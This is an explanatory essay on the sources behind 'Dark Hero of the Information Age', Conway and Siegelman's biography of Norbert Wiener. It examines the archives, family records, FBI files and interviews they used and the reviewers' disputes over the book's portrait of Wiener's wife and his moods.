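# How Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman researched "Dark Hero of the Information Age", their biography of Norbert Wiener

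## What was already known about Wiener before Dark Hero?

*Dark Hero of the Information Age* is a biography of the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) by the journalists Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman. Basic Books published it in 2005. Wiener spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. After the Second World War he refused to do military research and warned the public about the careless use of automatic machines. Four earlier books covered his life: two memoirs that Wiener published in the 1950s, a joint biography of Wiener and John von Neumann by Steve Heims (1980), and a scientific biography by Pesi Masani (1990). Judging what Conway and Siegelman discovered requires knowing what those four books contained.

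### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener was born in Columbia, Missouri. His father, Leo Wiener, was a Jewish immigrant from the Russian Empire who became professor of Slavic languages at Harvard and took charge of his son's education. Norbert entered high school at nine and Tufts College at eleven, graduated at fourteen, and earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen. He then studied with Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. The years after that were less brilliant. Wiener (1953) recounts in *Ex-Prodigy* that he taught at the University of Maine, wrote for an encyclopedia and a Boston newspaper, and did calculations at an army proving ground before he joined MIT in 1919. In 1926 he married Margaret Engemann, a German immigrant, and they had two daughters, Barbara and Peggy.

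Wiener made his early reputation in pure mathematics with his work on Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid or gas. Einstein had explained this motion by collisions with molecules. Wiener found a way to assign probabilities to the whole paths a particle might follow. In his model, the particle's displacement over any period follows a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the length of the period, and displacements over separate periods are independent. Mathematicians call this assignment of probabilities Wiener measure.

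During the war he turned to anti-aircraft guns. A gunner must aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, so Wiener treated the aircraft's past track as a statistical record, errors included, and derived equations to estimate its future position. Moving the gun was another problem, which engineers solved with feedback. They converted the gun's actual position into an electrical signal, compared it with the ordered position, and drove the gun to eliminate the difference.

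Wiener and his friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, came to think that bodies work in much the same way. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) observes that a person standing still is always beginning to fall and pulling back. He also compared nerves with the switches in a computer. A nerve fibre either carries an impulse or does not, and in the simplest junctions the next fibre fires only if enough incoming fibres deliver impulses within a short interval. At a wartime meeting in Princeton he brought physiologists together with engineers and computer designers, who found that they could share words such as "memory" and "feedback". He considered that meeting the birth of the new science. He named it in *Cybernetics* (1948), which made him famous.

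Irving Segal, in a biographical memoir that the National Academy of Sciences (2024) hosts online, ranks Wiener among the leading advocates of higher mathematics for practical use and credits his social ideas with influencing world culture. The mathematician Philip Davis, who sat in on one of Wiener's courses in 1950, recalls that colleagues respected Wiener for refusing military work but then did as they pleased. In *The Inner Turbulence of Genius*, Davis (2005) also describes a 1949 lecture to the American Mathematical Society at which Wiener talked about artificial limbs and wrote no equations that Davis could remember. Someone in the gallery shouted to ask where the mathematics was. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener argued that a society should rest on more than consumption, property and money. He also feared machines that nobody could switch off once started.

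### Two journalists of communication

Conway and Siegelman came to Wiener through their work on religious cults. Conway had a degree in journalism and had done doctoral study in communication at the University of Oregon. Siegelman had studied philosophy at Harvard, then philosophy and linguistics at Cambridge. Their first book, *Snapping* (1978), was about sudden personality changes in cults and self-help movements. They testified at congressional hearings on cults in 1979. *Holy Terror* (1982) examined how the American religious right used satellite television, computerized mailing and local networks to influence votes and beliefs.

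An interest in communication connects these books to the biography of Wiener. According to the profile of the pair published by the American Society for Cybernetics, they drew their approach more from the communication sciences than from psychology or sociology, and with *Dark Hero* they returned to the scientific foundations of their own work. They already admired Wiener when they began his biography. They also had long practice collecting first-person testimony about painful experiences. Neither had trained as a mathematician or a historian of science.

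The figures for how long Conway and Siegelman spent on the book rest on their own word. Mark Williams, in MIT Technology Review's *Cybernought* (2005), quotes their claim that it was "eight years in the making and a dozen more in the planning". By that count, they began planning it in the mid-1980s, soon after *Holy Terror*, and started work in about 1997. Davis and the American Society for Cybernetics also give eight years, though both probably got the figure from Conway and Siegelman.

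### What Wiener told, and what he left out

*Ex-Prodigy* covers Wiener's life from his birth to his marriage, and *I Am a Mathematician* runs from his arrival at MIT to a visit to India in 1953. Both are now available in one volume, *Norbert Wiener: A Life in Cybernetics*, with an introduction by the historian Ronald Kline. T. D. Wilson (2018), reviewing that volume, recommends the memoirs as sources for the history of science. The recommendation is fair if readers remember how Wiener wrote them. He dictated them, mainly from memory, and had few documents for his father's side of the family. His wife, Margaret, took down most of the first draft of *Ex-Prodigy* in Europe and Mexico in 1951, and Wiener thanks her for collaborating on the entire book. She, their daughters and most of his colleagues were alive to read the memoirs, so he could hardly have written freely about his marriage.

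In the introduction to *Ex-Prodigy*, Wiener set some limits on how he would tell his story. He acknowledged that a story of conflict between father and son invites Freudian language, but he declined to use it. He disliked what he called the vogue for the "emotional strip-tease".

Wiener was nevertheless very open about his father. Leo Wiener drilled the boy in languages and mathematics, mocked his clumsiness, and berated him as unfilial when he questioned Leo's theories of language. Wiener calls the pressure loving but also "unconscionably severe". He also admires his father, whom he credits with teaching him what scholarship demands, and pities him as a man who craved recognition as a philologist and looked for it from a half-grown son. Asked whether he would raise a child the same way, he answers that he never tried it with his own. *Small Wonder*, the review in Time, describes an austere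 father who was "somehow lovable", which is close to the balance Wiener was trying to strike.

Wiener is harsher about his mother. In *I Am a Mathematician* he reports that she resented being Jewish, disparaged Jews, and helped raise the children with a false impression of their origins. He learned the truth from his father at fifteen. He felt ashamed for years, and the shame contributed to his swings between conceit and abjectness.

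Half a century before *Dark Hero*, Wiener himself had published the substance of its story about the psychological harm that both his parents did him. Conway and Siegelman could add to that story or correct it without having to uncover it. In a review for the journal *Kybernetes*, Vallée (2006), a French cyberneticist who had known Wiener, nevertheless praises the book's originality in stressing the harm.

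Wiener's account of his own mind is more guarded. He describes the late 1930s as a time of confusion, which he attributes to his upbringing, the economic depression, the threat from Hitler, and quarrels over appointments at MIT. On Margaret's advice he consulted a doctor who had taken up psychoanalysis. The treatment lasted about half a year and failed. Wiener wanted to talk about his creative work and the poems of Heine that moved him to tears, while the analyst preferred dreams and accused him of resistance. Wiener later found analysts he liked better. The memoir's index has an entry for his psychoanalysis but none for depression. A reader would learn that he suffered from violent changes of mood, but not how bad the low periods became or what the people around him did about them.

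In his memoirs, Wiener presents his marriage almost entirely as a rescue. He dedicates *Ex-Prodigy* to Margaret, "Under whose gentle tutelage I first knew freedom", and closes it by thanking her for her love, advice and criticism. The second memoir has a few pages on the couple's early adjustments. In it he admits he feared that he had merely transferred to his wife "the impact of the conflicts already implicit in my own nature", but he does not develop the thought.

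His treatment of the McCulloch group is stranger. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, the self-taught mathematician Walter Pitts, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and the colleagues who studied the brain with them were among Wiener's closest collaborators until 1951. *Ex-Prodigy* stops too early to include them. *I Am a Mathematician* has whole chapters on the period when they worked together, but its index lists none of the three men. Rosenblueth, by contrast, appears throughout. Wiener writes that "a colleague of mine" had persuaded the Macy Foundation to hold its New York conferences on cybernetics. The colleague was very probably McCulloch, who chaired the series. Wiener had discussed McCulloch and Pitts by name in the introduction to *Cybernetics* in 1948, so their omission from the later book looks deliberate. He signed its preface in February 1955, a little over three years after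 he had broken with the group, and he gives no reason for leaving them out.

### Heims and Masani

Steve Heims's *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980) compares the two mathematicians. Von Neumann, born in Budapest, was at least as famous as Wiener. He helped design early computers and promoted the nuclear arms race, which Wiener opposed. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Heims explained that he wanted to connect a scientist's style of thought with personality and social circumstances, a subject on which he had found little written. Three chapters and part of a fourth explain the two men's mathematics to lay readers. Heims called the book a "double-biographical essay" and stated his own opinions openly so that readers could disagree with them.

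The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had reviewed Heims's book, replied in the same exchange that connections between a scientist's character and his equations exist but are hard to find, and that Heims had jumped to conclusions about them. In 2005 another physicist, Freeman Dyson, complained in his review of *Dark Hero* that Heims had drawn Wiener and von Neumann in black and white, with von Neumann as the villain. Heims answered in The New York Review of Books that only his chapters on the arms race could support that description. Elsewhere, he said, he had shown two friends who shared an interest in biology and in early 1945 were planning a research centre for engineering and neurology together. His defence is convincing about what the book covered, but it does not answer Peierls's objection to how Heims reasoned from character to equations.

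In the same letter, Heims responded to Dyson's implication that he had missed an important 1946 letter from von Neumann to Wiener. Heims replied that he had found it in the archives and had quoted from it over several pages. He was therefore using unpublished correspondence a quarter of a century before *Dark Hero*.

Masani had an advantage over Heims because he had worked with Wiener. He was an Indian mathematician who wrote papers with Wiener, and the chapter on India in *I Am a Mathematician* mentions him. Wiener's correspondence and manuscripts in the MIT archives include a letter of June 1956 catalogued as *P. Masani of The Institute of Science to Wiener* (1956). Masani's *Norbert Wiener, 1894–1964* sets out the mathematics and the philosophy in detail, and Davis recommends it to readers who want formulas and theorems. Masani, too, used unpublished Wiener material, and his acknowledgments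 thank an MIT archivist for it. His closeness to Wiener made him a reliable guide to the work, but it also gave him reasons to be tactful about Wiener's household.

It is less clear how much the family helped either man. Davis lists the relatives' cooperation and access to their records among Conway and Siegelman's advantages. Alexander Brown (2006), reviewing *Dark Hero of the Information Age* for *Physics Today*, describes the daughters' material as new and says it was released after Margaret's death. He says the two earlier biographies covered Wiener's politics and his science, which left the private man to be described.

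### The questions still open

*Dark Hero* surprised even Davis, who had reviewed Masani's biography of Wiener in 1995, knew Heims's, and had watched Wiener teach. He had not understood how extreme Wiener's highs and lows were. He knew several mathematicians whom the government had harassed during the McCarthy years, but he had not realized that Wiener was under suspicion too. Biographers still had to find out what the Federal Bureau of Investigation had collected on Wiener, and why.

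The largest gap was the reason Wiener suddenly and permanently ended relations with the McCulloch group in 1951. The people involved knew that McCulloch suffered a long depression afterward and Pitts a collapse. Davis believed that Conway and Siegelman were the first to print an explanation for the break. If the cause lay in Wiener's family, as they came to argue, the grateful portrait of Margaret in his memoirs needed checking against other people's memories, beginning with Barbara's and Peggy's.

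## What did the archives and government files supply?

Conway and Siegelman worked from three kinds of documents. The first was the Wiener papers at MIT, a collection of correspondence and manuscripts that the earlier biographers Heims and Masani had already used. The second was private family records, which Wiener's daughters controlled and which became available only after their mother's death. The third was files that government agencies had kept on Wiener and later declassified. The letters at MIT are the easiest to check, and many are now online. The family records and government files are harder to reach, so findings that depend on them need more care.

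### The Wiener papers

The collection fills 71 boxes and two half-boxes. According to MIT's guide to it, *Norbert Wiener papers*, the main body of material dates from 1898 to 1966, mostly from 1910 to 1963. The archivists divided it into four series: correspondence, personal records such as school grades and army papers, Wiener's own writings, and writings other people sent him. They filed the letters by date. About half of Wiener's writings in the collection never appeared in print.

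The American Institute of Physics catalogue entry, *Norbert Wiener papers, 1898-1966*, lists Wiener's main correspondents, including Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell, Margaret Mead, Henry Kissinger and T. S. Eliot, who had studied philosophy at Harvard and wrote to Wiener from Oxford. It also lists von Neumann, Rosenblueth, McCulloch and Lettvin, so a biographer can follow the growth of cybernetics through the letters of the 1940s.

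The material from Wiener's youth is unusually rich. His letters home began in 1910, when he was at Cornell, living away from his family for the first time. He wrote affectionately to his parents and sisters in Latin, German, French and English. Most of the early letters went to his father, Leo. Wiener asked about Leo's latest project, offered or sought advice about Leo's critics, and responded to Leo's suggestions for his own work. At twenty-three he asked his father's permission to join the army.

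MIT's archivists take these letters as evidence of a close relationship. Conway and Siegelman emphasize the damage Leo did. As the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville summarizes their argument in his review, Leo drove the boy in a way people would now call abusive. The letters are compatible with both views. One advantage they have over *Ex-Prodigy* is that Wiener wrote them at the time. But he was writing to his father, whose approval he wanted, so he had good reason to leave out his resentment.

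The archive is much thinner for the years of Wiener's marriage. According to the guide to the *Norbert Wiener papers*, few personal letters to his family survive from after 1926, the year he married. Until 1934, the collection has mostly letters to him and few copies of his replies. He also did much of his work at MIT by talking. For example, he worked with the engineer Vannevar Bush on Bush's computing machines in the 1920s, but they left few letters about it. Anyone who wanted to describe Wiener at home had to find other records or ask people who had been there.

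### The page from the New York World

In a 2014 talk, which Technology and Society printed in shortened form, Conway and Siegelman recall finding a yellowed page from the New York World of October 7, 1906, in the MIT boxes. Its headline was "The Most Remarkable Boy in the World", and its picture showed a small boy standing on a pile of great books. Wiener was eleven and had just finished high school. They say the arc of his life became clear to them that day.

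The newspaper had described the young Wiener's eyes as "almost uncanny in their gaze". Near the end of the talk, Conway and Siegelman return to the phrase to describe the adult Wiener's foresight about technology. They drew a theme from an object they had found in a box and used it to connect the child to the man. This is a magazine writer's method, and it makes a biography readable, but it can also make a life look more unified than it was.

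The page is good evidence of how the press presented Wiener but weaker evidence of what he was like, because his father was promoting him. Freeman Dyson, reviewing *Dark Hero* in The New York Review of Books, recounts how Leo advertised his son's achievements in newspapers and magazines while insisting that the boy had no special gifts, only better training. Wiener had told that story himself in *Ex-Prodigy*, where he complained that the public would credit his successes to his father and blame him for his failures. Conway and Siegelman's find therefore vividly illustrated something already known. Their picture credit identifies the collection but gives the location only as "Box X", which looks like an unfilled placeholder.

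### Checking the letters today

Dyson praises the detailed references in *Dark Hero* to letters, interviews and unpublished papers. In 2005, readers who wanted to follow up the letters generally had to visit the archive. They can now do much of this from home using MIT's online collection, *Norbert Wiener papers*. It has 389 items, many of them whole folders of letters, starting with those from 1898 to 1909. Folder numbers in MIT's guide go as high as 861, so a large part of the collection is probably still available only on paper.

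The catalogue entry for Masani's 1956 letter to Wiener places it in box 15, folder 217, and links to a scan of the folder. A reader who has a date or folder number from a biographer's notes can use an entry like this to find the original and read a quotation in context.

For a separate project on cybernetics, the University of Illinois Archives digitized some of Wiener's papers, along with papers of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and McCulloch. *The Cybernetics Thought Collective*, a 2019 white paper, describes the project's aim of using software to find connections between documents. The project's digital collection holds 626 items. Its most useful feature for Wiener's biography is that readers can view papers from his files and McCulloch's together.

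### What the family supplied

The family made two later gifts to MIT. In 1971 Margaret Wiener gave 35 volumes of foreign editions of her husband's books, nine tapes of his lectures and colloquiums, and a film of the couple's interview on Japanese television. In 1994, five years after her death, the family added photographs and information about Margaret. Both earlier biographies were already in print, so only Conway and Siegelman could use the 1994 addition.

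Wiener's daughters, Barbara and Peggy, also gave Conway and Siegelman free access to his private papers and the family records, according to Dyson's review in The New York Review of Books. Peggy had written in a letter that serious questions about her father's life and his relations with colleagues remained unanswered, and that it was "very important to tell the whole story". Barbara agreed. Neither daughter had been on speaking terms with Margaret.

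Reviewers agree that this material was new but describe it only vaguely. Glanville mentions previously unavailable material "in the family and other archives". Neither Davis nor Brown describes the records in detail. The difference between records and interviews, which the phrase "family material" hides, matters for the book's harshest claims about the marriage. A letter or diary from the 1940s would show what someone thought at the time, while a daughter's recollection half a century later is a different kind of evidence.

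The daughters' control of the records is another reason for caution. They had a serious grievance against their mother, Margaret, and they decided which outsiders could read the papers. This does not make the records unreliable, but Margaret had no say in what the biographers saw, except through whatever she had written or kept that survived her.

### Von Neumann's letter of November 1946

An argument over one letter from von Neumann to Wiener shows that a reviewer can easily mistake a known document for a neglected one. In the letter, von Neumann wrote at length about the human brain and possible ways to study it. He told Wiener that he was "most anxious" for his reaction and felt an intense need to discuss the subject with him. Dyson sees in the letter an early vision of molecular biology and proof that the two men shared a passion for understanding living things.

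In his review, Dyson praised Masani for finding and reproducing documents "that the other biographers have missed". His main example was this letter, which Masani printed in full. Heims had quoted parts of it on pages 203 to 205 of his own book, as he pointed out in his reply in The New York Review of Books.

Heims therefore brought the letter to readers first, Masani later published the full text, and *Dark Hero* came third. The scanned folder *Correspondence, 1946 October-December* covers the month when von Neumann wrote the letter, so it is a place to start looking for the original.

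Dyson could still prefer Conway and Siegelman's interpretation, but that would not mean they had discovered something new. He credits them with showing a friendship based on common interests and respect, and with citing Heims often without accepting all his judgments. The letter is good evidence of warmth and shared interests in late 1946, but not of how the two men got on after von Neumann took government money for his research and Wiener refused it. Dyson writes that they saw little of each other from then on.

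### The wartime report and the letters to Reuther

Early in 1942 Wiener sent Washington a report on the mathematics of prediction that he had developed for anti-aircraft guns. The government classified the report, which was nicknamed the "Yellow Peril" for its yellow covers and difficult equations. Vallée notes that it came out as a book in 1949, under the title *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. Heims and Masani could therefore read it in print. The Wiener papers also contain wartime letters that document some of his progress with his engineer, Julian Bigelow.

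In their talk in Technology and Society, Conway and Siegelman argue that the report was important because Wiener used it to move the study of control out of power engineering and into communication. They also find in it an early measure of information, based on how probable a message is among all those someone might have sent. The report's date, 1942, matters because Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician, is much better known for information theory. The report is stronger evidence of who had the idea first than anyone's later memory, provided that the passage was in the original and not added for the 1949 edition.

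The reviewers give different impressions of how well Wiener's gun predictor worked. Glanville concluded from *Dark Hero* that it was about ten times as accurate as the rival system from Bell, and that Wiener resented the choice of an inferior design. Dyson says the army chose Bell's system because it needed something it could mass-produce quickly. In his account, neither system could hit aircraft reliably until 1944, when shells got fuses that used radar to explode near the target. The Wiener–Bigelow device was never tested in combat.

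Davis learned from the book that in late 1946 Wiener refused to let the aircraft maker Boeing see the report, which was later sold in bookshops. Davis considers this inconsistent with Wiener's belief that scientific information should be open to everyone. It did fit his refusal to help the military, which he announced in January 1947 in an Atlantic Monthly article titled "A Scientist Rebels".

Wiener's letters to the union leader Walter Reuther concern a different danger. He feared that automatic factories would put large numbers of people out of work, and he also met Reuther to discuss it. MIT holds the correspondence in the Wiener papers, and the Reuther Library at Wayne State University has copies, which the archival directory SNAC dates to 1949–1952. During those years Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in which he predicted that automation would make the depression of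 the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". The letters are evidence that he tried to get a powerful organization to prepare, as well as warning the public.

The letters were probably not a discovery either. Archivists at two institutions catalogued them, and biographers could read them without the family's help. Davis does not mention them when he goes through what he learned from *Dark Hero*. It is still unclear which of Wiener's biographers used them first.

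### Wiener in Japan

The book says little about Wiener's visits to Japan in 1935 and 1956, a gap that a later find made clear. Shikao Ikehara, a Japanese mathematician and former student of Wiener's, saved letters, postcards, photographs and newspaper articles from the visits. When Ikehara died in 1984, he left them to his last graduate student, Osamu Hirota, who showed a selection at a conference in Melbourne in 2016. Technology and Society's *Introducing a New Archive* describes the collection and compares it with *Dark Hero*, which has a few paragraphs on the first visit and only part of a sentence on the second.

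Wiener's second visit was a two-month lecture tour at the invitation of the national broadcaster NHK and nine scientific institutes. Newspapers explained cybernetics to their readers, and he talked with industrialists about automation and unemployment. Hirota believes the tour helped start Japanese information technology, though as Ikehara's student he may be inclined to rate it highly.

Conway and Siegelman could not have used a privately held collection they did not know about. But MIT had owned a film of the Wieners on Japanese television since 1971, and its catalogue lists Ikehara as a correspondent. The archive had clues to a longer story, though the biographers wrote about other subjects instead.

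### The FBI and the CIA

The government files were the book's most heavily advertised source. Basic Books promised "newly declassified" documents from the Second World War and the Cold War. The wartime report cannot have been one of them, because it had been on sale since 1949. Book News (2004) said the documents showed how the CIA and FBI "sought to quash Wiener's social activism".

The chapter "A Government Reacts" takes up this story. Davis says the book gives two chapters to the McCarthy era, which he dates from 1947 to 1954, and he describes the FBI as hostile to Wiener in those years. He attributes the suspicion largely to the company Wiener kept. Wiener had friends and correspondents all over the world and did not choose them by their politics, so people hunting for communists were almost bound to notice him. Wiener also refused military work and criticized scientists who did it. By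 the end of 1954, after the Senate censured McCarthy, he was in the clear. Vallée likewise reports that the FBI eventually stopped pursuing Wiener for his opinions.

An extract from The New York Times in the Cybernetics Society's *Recent Reviews of "Dark Hero of the Information Age"* gives another reason for the attention, Wiener's interest in Soviet cybernetics. That may explain some of it, but he did not visit the Soviet Union until 1960, long after the period Davis describes. Neither Davis nor Vallée says which official opened the FBI inquiry or when. Both write only about the FBI, so the CIA's part is supported only by the much briefer claim by Book News.

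"Quash" is a strong word for the dossier, suspicion and years of anxiety that the reviewers describe, though these were serious. If the agencies did try to silence Wiener, they failed. He published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950, taught in Paris in 1951 on a Fulbright fellowship sponsored by the United States government, lectured in India in 1954 and received the National Medal of Science from President Johnson in 1964.

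Outside confirmation is limited. In 2018 the journalist JPat Brown asked the FBI for its "preprocessed" files on Wiener, meaning those it had already prepared for release. The records-request site MuckRock lists the result as "No Responsive Documents". The FBI may have had other files, but the request produced nothing to compare with the book. Vallée, who spent time with Wiener in Paris and New England in the early 1950s, recalled hearing that people regarded Wiener as "pink" rather than "red". His recollection makes the suspicion believable but does not show what any agent wrote down.

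Wiener described his break with military research in *I Am a Mathematician*, but he finished that book in early 1955, only months after the pressure had eased, and he could not have told the government's side without access to its files. Heims said he had covered Wiener's public stand against the witch hunts, but Davis had not known that the FBI suspected Wiener. The government files probably added more to what readers knew of Wiener's public life than any other documents Conway and Siegelman used.

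## Whom did the authors interview, and whom did they miss?

Few of Wiener's personal letters to his family survive from after his marriage, so Conway and Siegelman depended on people who had known him to learn about his moods, his marriage and his conduct as a father. Most of this testimony was given years or decades after the events. Its value depends on who was speaking and what that person had been able to observe.

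### The witnesses

Reviewers identify three people who gave the authors testimony. The most important were Wiener's daughters, Barbara and Peggy, who grew up in his house and were close to seventy when Conway and Siegelman started work in about 1997. The third was Jerome Lettvin of the McCulloch group, then in his late seventies, whom Brown calls one of the book's informants.

Lettvin had known Wiener as a much younger colleague. As a medical student in Chicago he introduced Pitts to McCulloch, and in 1943 he took Pitts to Wiener's office at MIT. The science writer Amanda Gefter retells the visit in an article reprinted with notes in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2016). By Lettvin's account, Wiener skipped the introductions and led Pitts to a blackboard where he was working out a proof. Pitts asked questions and made suggestions, and before they had finished with the second blackboard,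 Lettvin could see that Wiener had found his new right-hand man. Lettvin had therefore seen firsthand how Wiener worked, but he was also one of the men Wiener cut off in 1951, so he had reason to resent Margaret, whom the book blames for the break.

It is unclear whether Conway and Siegelman interviewed Julian Bigelow, Wiener's wartime engineer. In their 2014 talk, published as *Reintroducing Wiener*, they quote him as saying that Wiener was always working on "the problem after next". They could have heard this from Bigelow himself or found it in an earlier source.

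Descriptions of the other interviews are general. Hachette Book Group, which now owns Basic Books, advertises "exclusive access" to Wiener's closest relatives, friends and colleagues. Wired's reviewer, in an extract reprinted by the Cybernetics Society, praised the vivid accounts by Wiener's children and colleagues. Dyson wrote that the authors had interviewed "most of the surviving witnesses". None of them gives a number or names a former student. At least three people who remembered Wiener were alive when the book came out and commented on it: Davis, his friend Ed Block and Vallée. None mentions having spoken to the authors, though they may have.

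### What Margaret's death changed

Margaret Wiener, Norbert's widow, died in 1989 at ninety-five. Both Brown and Dyson connect the daughters' openness with her death, which Dyson says removed the main obstacle to telling the whole story. Heims and Masani, who wrote earlier biographies, would have had to describe the marriage while she was alive. Heims published his nine years before her death, and Masani's came out so soon afterward that he must have written most of it before she died.

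Conway and Siegelman also started too late to interview Pitts and McCulloch, who died within four months of each other in 1969, or Rosenblueth, Wiener's closest scientific friend, who died in 1970. The biographers had to learn what these men had thought from letters or from people who outlived them.

Dyson notes that Conway and Siegelman never spoke with Margaret, who had died about eight years before they started work. Her death freed the daughters to talk, but it also meant that the person best able to contradict them could not respond.

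### Wiener's moods

Drawing on the book, Dyson describes depressions that lasted several months, followed by periods of restless, creative activity. The depressions came more often when Wiener stayed at home, which was one reason he travelled so much. Lecturing and talking to admirers kept his spirits up. His family could well have noticed this pattern, but Barbara and Peggy left home as early as they could and had little contact with either parent afterward, so they were poor sources on his last decade.

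People outside the family could easily miss the low periods. Davis learned from *Dark Hero* that Wiener had been very depressed in the spring of 1950, when Davis and Block were sitting in on his course. Davis remembered that Wiener would stop halfway through writing an integral to rail against the press. Block, whose recollections appeared beside Davis's review, remembered the course as inspiring and exciting. Their memories are consistent with the book, since a depressed man can still teach well, but they show that the interviews brought out something these students had not seen and could not have confirmed.

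"Manic depression", now called bipolar disorder, is a stronger claim than depression, because a diagnosis requires at least one distinct period of abnormally high or irritable mood and unusual energy. A description of the book on a University of York page refers to Wiener's "lifelong battle with manic-depression". Brown treats the illness as a fact and says Wiener's upbringing induced it. Dyson is more careful, saying that a modern psychiatrist would "probably" have made the diagnosis and leaving open whether the cause was Leo's training or heredity. Dean's (2005) New York Times review, *A Brilliant Mind and an Anguished Life*, mentions only episodes of deep depression.

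None of these reviewers cites a medical record, a doctor's opinion or a letter of the time for the manic-depressive label. The best evidence from Wiener's lifetime is his memoirs, which describe his mood swings and psychoanalysis but give no diagnosis. Together with his daughters' testimony, they make long depressions very likely. The evidence for mania is weaker. His restless creative activity might have been a symptom, or simply how a talkative and gifted man behaved when he felt well. Davis, a mathematician, read the same book and wondered about Asperger's syndrome instead. His disagreement with Dyson, a physicist, is a good reason to treat both diagnoses as guesses.

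### Margaret and the daughters

*Dark Hero* reports that Wiener's parents arranged his marriage. Margaret had been his father Leo's student, and according to Dyson they chose her to take over looking after their son. Early in the marriage she told a friend, "Norbert does the math and I do the arithmetic." Dyson says she did the job well, running a frugal household, coping with Norbert's moods and raising their daughters.

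The rest of the portrait is much harsher. Dyson reports that Margaret fervently admired Hitler and displayed German and English copies of *Mein Kampf* in her bedroom. Her openness about these views angered her Jewish husband, many of whose friends were victims of the Nazis. When the daughters began to have boyfriends, she falsely accused them of sexual misconduct. Once, when they came home with pierced ears, she accused them of trying to seduce their father.

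Barbara and Peggy could testify directly to what their mother had said to them and what she kept in her bedroom. Quarrels of this kind seldom leave written records, so it would be unreasonable to reject the sisters' account for lack of a document. Their agreement makes the account more credible, but less so than agreement between two strangers would, because they shared a grievance and had had half a century to compare memories.

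Margaret's motives are more open to doubt. According to Dean, the authors believe she dreamed of being a high-status professor's wife who presided over an intellectual salon. Brown says they think this ambition explains both her protectiveness toward Wiener and her efforts to damage his friendships. Dean writes that the authors "theorize" about her dislike of McCulloch, and the word is fair, because a daughter can report an accusation she heard but can only infer what her mother hoped to gain by it. Reviewers go further when they use the words "paranoid" and "crazy", and none of them mentions a doctor who examined her.

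Wiener is less clear as a father. After reading the book, Glanville thought Wiener was a decent father and that his wife, Margaret, was probably more disturbed than he was. Yet their daughters drifted away from both parents. None of the reviewers explains what Wiener did when Margaret accused the girls, which would be a better test of his decency than his general good nature.

Brown also complains that Margaret drops out of the story after 1951, so her influence on Wiener's later career is unclear. This is probably because both daughters were adults by then. Without them, the authors had no comparable witnesses inside the house, and Brown found that the book turned to Wiener's activities in India and the Soviet Union.

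### The niece's letter

Dyson praised Conway and Siegelman for "a thorough job of historical research" and found their evidence against Margaret well documented, but he wondered whether their story was true. He thought the book read more like a novel than a biography, with Wiener as its dark hero and Margaret as its dark villain. He suggested that its main purpose might be to let the daughters tell their side. He wrote that Margaret could no longer answer and had left no friend to speak for her.

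Hope Franklin O'Neill answered on Margaret's behalf in a letter to The New York Review of Books in September 2005. She was the daughter of Wiener's sister Constance and Philip Franklin, an MIT mathematician and longtime friend of Wiener. Wiener often visited their house in Belmont, where his mother lived for twenty years. O'Neill had been Peggy's friend and classmate and had spent much time in the Wiener household. She also visited Margaret in New Hampshire several times in the last decade of her aunt's life. Dyson was therefore wrong that nobody remained to speak for Margaret, although O'Neill quoted his remark with gratitude.

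O'Neill remembered Margaret as a good sport and the most stable member of a gifted but unusual family. Margaret had her nieces and nephews to stay for a week at a time in the summer and fed them very well, while keeping Norbert's working time free and catering to his strict vegetarian diet. She had come to America at fourteen, lived through hard years in the West and earned her way to graduate school at Harvard. Later she raised her daughters in places as distant as China and tried to give them normal school and college years. O'Neill denied outright that her aunt was frigid, scheming, crazy or "quasi-Nazi".

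O'Neill wrote that the authors had never contacted her or Wiener's two other nieces, though all three were alive. She also wrote that they had quoted few of his distinguished younger colleagues but had quoted amply from a less impressive circle around him. She questioned the use of "notoriously subjective personal interviews" as primary sources and argued that biographers who rely on them should at least seek the widest range of views. She had not sought an interview, but if the authors had asked for one, she would have vouched for the basic decency of both her aunt and her uncle.

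The letter is strong evidence of a gap in the interviewing. A classmate of Peggy's who had stayed in the house was an obvious person to ask, and O'Neill's complaint that nobody did so qualifies Dyson's praise. The letter is more limited as evidence about Margaret. O'Neill acknowledged that she could not know everything her cousins had experienced, and a woman may be generous to a visiting niece and cruel to her daughters in private. O'Neill did not mention the copies of *Mein Kampf*, though a regular visitor's memory of them would have been especially useful. Like Barbara and Peggy, she was relying on memory. She also called her uncle "mercurial and often demanding", which fits their description of his moods.

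The New York Review of Books printed her letter together with one from Heims, without a reply from Conway and Siegelman. Their *Reintroducing Wiener*, which was about Wiener's science and warnings, did not address her criticisms either.

### Colleagues and Krantz's objection

O'Neill did not say which distinguished colleagues she had in mind, so her complaint about them is hard to test. Lettvin, at least, was distinguished, since Dyson calls him a leading experimental biologist. But she was right that the choice of colleagues matters, because people who met Wiener professionally disagreed about him. In their online biography *Norbert Wiener*, J. J. O'Connor and E. F. Robertson quote two mathematicians. Hans Freudenthal considered Wiener a poor listener and a famously bad lecturer, though he found Wiener's self-praise playful and never offensive. David Kendall liked to remember Wiener talking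 endlessly to spellbound undergraduates late one night at an Oxford college, but he also knew people who found Wiener's company unwelcome.

Stories about Wiener's eccentricity need particular caution. In the sidebar to Davis's review, Block recalled a lecture at which a student pointed out a mistake in a proof. Wiener studied it for about five minutes, agreed and promised to correct it. At the next class he began the proof again, made the same mistake and went on to the end. Block warned that some of the stories students told about Wiener might not be true. Davis recommends *Dark Hero* to readers who want more such stories. People had been repeating them for fifty years when Conway and Siegelman began collecting, which is long enough for anecdotes to be embellished.

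Steven Krantz (2007), a mathematician who reviewed *Dark Hero* for Technology and Society Magazine, objected that the authors set out to establish that Wiener "was, in essence, crazy". Krantz accepted that Wiener behaved erratically and had a chaotic temperament, but also considered him a fine scholar, an inspiring teacher and "in most respects a fine man". He credited the book with a keen sense of Wiener at each stage of life and with showing a side of him that not everyone saw.

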